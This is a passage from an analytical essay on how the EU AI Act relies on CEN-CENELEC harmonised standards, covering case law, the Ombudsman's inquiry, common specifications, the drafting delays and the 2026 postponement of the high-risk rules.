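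Five years before their article, the Court of Justice had gone beyond *Fra.bo* in *James Elliott* (2016). An Irish builder had sued the supplier of crushed stone that swelled and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. The contract dispute depended on a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It relied on the fact that the Commission requests the standard, must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and decides whether to publish the reference.

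This confirms half of the bind, because the court no longer treats a cited standard as a purely private text. It also offers an answer to the other half. If the Commission keeps control from the request to the citation, it arguably never hands over the discretion that *Meroni* protects. That defence depends on how much control the Commission really has. The court didn't decide the point, and nobody had asked it to strike the standard down.

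The European Commission's account of its role has shifted. In January 2025 it wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce. When the Ombudsman asked how that fitted with the *James Elliott* judgment, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months. Since the judgment, it has moved its references to harmonised standards from the notices series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. But in the same reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission maintained that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard has followed the proper procedure and fits the law.

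That division of labour is easy to defend for crushed stone but harder for AI, because the gap a standard permits between groups is both technical content and a policy choice. The Commission can turn down a standard whose figure it dislikes, as it turned down ISO/IEC 42001, but this gives it less control than choosing the figure itself. This is the critique's most persuasive point, though it identifies a legal risk, not an established breach. Courts have had little chance to test it on AI, since the first standard gained legal effect under the Act only in October 2026.

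### Who may read a standard, and who may object

If harmonised standards are part of EU law, as *James Elliott* held, people should be able to read them without paying. But national standards bodies own the copyright and sell copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, including one on children's chemistry sets, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the organisations, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure based on the rule of law and free access to EU law.

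The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but only once it has published their references. On that reading, anyone can now request the quality management standard, but the right does not extend to drafts, meeting minutes or lists of participants. The public would then get free access to a rule only when it is too late to change it. The exception is the public enquiry, when anyone may comment on a finished draft through a national body.

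Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the European Parliament had no binding veto over harmonised standards, and it still has none. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, Parliament or a Member State can object that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission, which approved the standard in the first place, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it. Parliament can, however, block the Commission from adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems.

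### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which would mean publishing the experts' affiliations, having consultants name their clients, releasing minutes and working documents, and balancing the membership.

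The European Commission objected that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, that rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the rules wholesale, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company's engineer can take part and still say who pays them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed. Under their current code of conduct, participants should not reveal other participants' identities or employers without those people's consent.

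The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up this gap in April 2026. In her letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness during drafting.

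The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, carrying out a "meaningful substantive review" of their work and making efforts to involve civil society. This supports the Commission's defence on its most important point, although an Ombudsman judges good administration and cannot settle whether a delegation is lawful under *Meroni*.

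She sided more with the complainant on transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and added several suggestions, which do not bind the Commission. CEN and CENELEC are outside her mandate, so any change to their confidentiality rules depends on them and on how hard the Commission presses them.

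## What became of standardisation under the final Act

The Ombudsman looked at how the Commission runs the system, but the decision to rely on CEN and CENELEC belongs to the EU's legislature. The legislature has chosen to rely on them twice since Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote, when it adopted the Act in 2024 and when it amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. There is no known statement by Veale since 2023 on how the final Act treats standards. Several of the Act's provisions deal with things he criticised, though there is no evidence that his work led to them.

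### What the legislature added

Article 40 of the 2021 proposal was a single sentence that gave the presumption of conformity to systems that follow cited standards. The final version keeps that rule and adds requirements for how the standards should be developed. The Commission must consult the AI Board, where the Member States sit, and stakeholders, including a new advisory forum, when it prepares a request to the standards bodies. Participants in standardisation must ensure "a balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of everyone concerned.

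The Act's new duties only partly answer Veale's complaint about representation. They refer back to Regulation 1025/2012, which he and Zuiderveen Borgesius already doubted would lead to meaningful engagement, and Article 40 sets no consequence if a committee stays unbalanced. The Commission consults the advisory forum on the standardisation request, which lists the subjects a standard should cover, but it doesn't have to consult the forum on the finished standard, where a figure such as the permitted gap in accuracy between groups would appear.

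Under Article 67, the forum brings together companies, civil society and academics, balancing commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats. Rights specialists therefore meet the standards bodies regularly, which the proposal did not provide for. But the forum can only advise, and it started late. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. By then the Commission had issued two requests for AI standards and cited the first resulting standard.

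Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these organisations must set out whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and how they would respond. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment of rights is therefore made by an organisation that knows the setting in which the system will be used, unlike the drafters of a general standard.

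The duty is narrow, however. A city council that bought the hiring software from the earlier example would have to make the assessment, but most private employers would not. The assessment also does not change what the vendor has to show before sale. The 2026 amendment reduced the paperwork by letting organisations refer to their data protection impact assessment for points it already covers. Standards may come to influence this area too, since JTC 21 is working on a document on assessing the impact on fundamental rights, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

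Article 85 directly addresses one objection from 2021 by allowing anyone, including an organisation, to complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act. The Commission's AI Office may also act on complaints about the systems it supervises. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, which could give a rejected applicant specific grounds for a complaint.

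The authority must take a complaint into account, but the Act doesn't oblige it to decide the case. EU data protection law, by contrast, lets a complainant go to court if an authority does nothing. The complaint must also concern an infringement of the Act, so people can't use it to challenge a standard as too weak.

### Common specifications as the alternative

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, and a system that follows them gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. In a February 2022 thread, Veale preferred common specifications, provided the Commission made them inclusively. If the Commission limited the accuracy gap between groups to five percentage points, for example, the figure would appear in a public legal act that anyone could read for free. Parliament or a Member State could ask the Court of Justice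 to annul the act. Since the Commission would be using its own power, nobody could object under *Meroni* that it had handed its discretion to a private body.

The legislature made the Commission's power to adopt common specifications narrower than the Commission had proposed. Under the 2021 draft, the Commission could adopt them if no standards existed, if it considered existing ones insufficient, or if it saw a need to address a specific safety or fundamental rights concern. Under the final Article 41, it must first ask the standards bodies for a standard, and may act only if no body accepts the request or if the standard is late, departs from the request or "insufficiently" addresses fundamental rights concerns. It also cannot act if it has already cited a standard covering the same requirements or expects to cite one within a reasonable period.

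The ground about fundamental rights comes close to Veale's worry, but the further condition removes much of its value. Harmonised standards keep their priority even where they have failed once. If the Commission cited a standard on bias and later concluded that the standard neglected applicants with disabilities, it would have to withdraw the citation before it could write its own rules. If it later cited a better standard on the same requirements, it would have to repeal those rules.

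In another respect, common specifications bind providers more tightly than harmonised standards do. A provider that doesn't use harmonised standards has to describe its own solution in its technical documentation, while under Article 41 a provider that departs from a common specification must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. A Member State that finds a common specification inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission then decides whether to amend it.

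In 2025, Karen Yeung, who works on law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, head of Beyond Reach Consulting, made a proposal similar to what Veale prefers. According to the University of Birmingham, they would leave CEN, CENELEC and ETSI the standards that mainly make products compatible or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee common specifications where the interests of affected people conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting those interests causes serious political disagreement. Yeung wanted the Commission to begin at once because the AI standards were already late. The Ada Lovelace Institute's more modest proposal would use common specifications to address the rights and safety concerns that harmonised standards miss.

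Sorting standards into two tracks would be difficult, because a single standard on accuracy can specify both how to count errors and how many are acceptable. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria. A permanent second track would also need a change in the law, because Article 41 requires the Commission to try the standards bodies first.

It is also fair to object that the Commission is not itself democratic. Nobody elects the officials who would write the text, representatives of the Member States would vote on it in a committee, and Parliament would have no veto. Companies lobby the Commission too. Veale's condition therefore matters, because a text that a few officials wrote in private would hardly improve on JTC 21. Article 41 partly meets the condition by requiring the Commission to consult the advisory forum on common specifications. The better argument for common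 specifications is that the Commission would be responsible for them, and could no longer say, as it did in January 2025, that it was "not responsible for the content".

So far the Commission has not wanted that responsibility. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that officials had told EU lawmakers they had neither the time nor the resources. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission confirmed that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if finished standards failed its review. But most of the standards were still unfinished by then, and Article 41 lets the Commission act on that ground too.

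### Drafting against the clock

The Commission first requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. That would have given providers more than a year to work with the standards before the high-risk rules applied in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month providers would have to comply. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to national officials, gives this timeline and projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

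People involved in the work explain the delay differently. The presentation lists the technical difficulty, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns* (Bertuzzi, 2025) quotes Adam Leon Smith, who leads part of the work, as calling it an "oversimplification" to blame large technology companies for deliberate delay, as some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees had. Smith pointed to the complexity of the task, such as the need to reconcile the protection of fundamental rights with international standards. In November 2025 the Commission told JTC 21 that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Smith's account fits Veale's critique better than the Commission's, because more technical experts would not settle a disagreement about rights.

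At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). The working groups would see those drafts "for information and final comments". If a draft then did well in the public enquiry, it could skip the national bodies' formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version of the standard.

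Leaders of several of the standards projects protested within days. According to MLex, they argued that the plan broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC had already addressed much of this in their announcement. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, said they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and pointed out that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission supported them. A month later, JTC 21's new calendar put strict time limits on resolving comments, which was close to what Smith had warned against in February.

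The public can still comment, as CEN and CENELEC say, but if a standard skips the formal vote, those comments do not change the version that providers use first. This hurts consumer groups and trade unions, which have no vote and depend on comments to get a text changed, more than members of the drafting group, who wrote the text. The Commission could cite a standard with a flaw that somebody had already reported, and the presumption of conformity would apply until a corrected version replaced it. The remaining safeguard is the Commission's review before citation, and it has promised to assess all the requested drafts before they go to public enquiry.

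Consensus is slow because people who disagree can hold up a text, and a deadline makes it harder for them to do so. This pressure also weakens the case against common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission justified its commitment to harmonised standards partly by the "consensus by industry and societal players" behind them. Each step the standards bodies skip reduces the consensus behind the finished standard.

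### How missing standards delayed the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply once standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that some governments had gone further and called for a freeze on parts of the Act until the standards were ready. They argued that companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks.

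The legislature chose fixed dates. The rules for the listed areas, such as hiring, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards, the lack of guidance and common specifications, and the slow creation of national authorities. The duties begin on the new dates whether or not CEN and CENELEC have finished the standards, so late standards no longer delay the rules unless the legislature postpones them again.

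The postponement is strong evidence for Veale's view that the real rule-making happens in standardisation. The standards are voluntary, and Article 10 and the articles around it were already law, yet the legislature did not think it reasonable to apply those articles without the standards. The evidence has limits, because the absence of national authorities might have forced a postponement anyway. But the lack of voluntary standards would not normally delay a law by more than a year.

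If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. If the vendor of the hiring software lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the essential requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The postponement therefore gives vendors 16 more months to bring to market systems that can stay exempt after the rules begin to apply.

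The amendment left Article 41 unchanged and added to Article 40. The Commission must now ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the Act and the law on their own product sector at the same time, which gives CEN and CENELEC more to write. Machinery moves out of the Act's main regime into its own sector's law. Until that law has its own AI standards or common specifications, machinery that follows those made under the AI Act is presumed to conform to the sector law as well.

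Elsewhere the legislature took rule-making powers away from the Commission. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, but it will now publish guidance with a voluntary template. The stated reason is flexibility for providers. Yeung and Shaw wanted the opposite, though monitoring plans are a much less disputed subject than bias or accuracy.

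### The standards in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, which they adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard went through a formal vote instead of taking the shortcut that skips it. The vote closed on 11 June, according to a distributor's listing, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). As CEN-CENELEC point out, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, so the drafters had some outside input.

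Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission published the reference to EN 18286 on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was nearly three and a half years after the first request. EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard the Commission is known to have cited by early December 2026, and it covers one of the ten subjects requested.

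ETUC's newsletter shows how far apart the drafts were a year earlier.

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Public enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted; public enquiry planned by February 2026 |
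| Risk management | More than 400 requests to reconsider points under review |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft after the Commission found problems |
| Datasets | First working draft still to come; more contributions needed |
| Bias | First working draft still to come |

Work on datasets and bias, which involves some of the most disputed value choices, was furthest behind. The delay is consistent with those choices slowing the work, though a lack of specialists could also explain it. Veale's question about whose judgement counts also applies to the planned scope of the bias standard, which includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. The wording does not exclude other kinds of bias, but it does not mention what applicants might object to.

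The timetable has slipped since then. JTC 21 had hoped to finish the risk management draft in mid-December 2025, but DIN opened it to public comment only in September 2026. The October 2025 measures were supposed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. By January, several were not expected until April 2027. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. If the others took as long, providers in the listed areas would have roughly five months to apply them before December 2027, instead of the 16 months the original plan allowed between delivery and application.

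The same January report from CADE describes the Commission's fallback, a set of non-binding guidelines for use if the standards are still missing. The July amendment also requires separate guidelines by August 2027 on how the Act fits with product laws. Guidelines would show the vendor of the hiring software how officials read "sufficiently representative", but following them would not give the vendor the presumption of conformity. They would also let the Commission influence the value choices without the Member State vote and advisory forum consultation that common specifications require.
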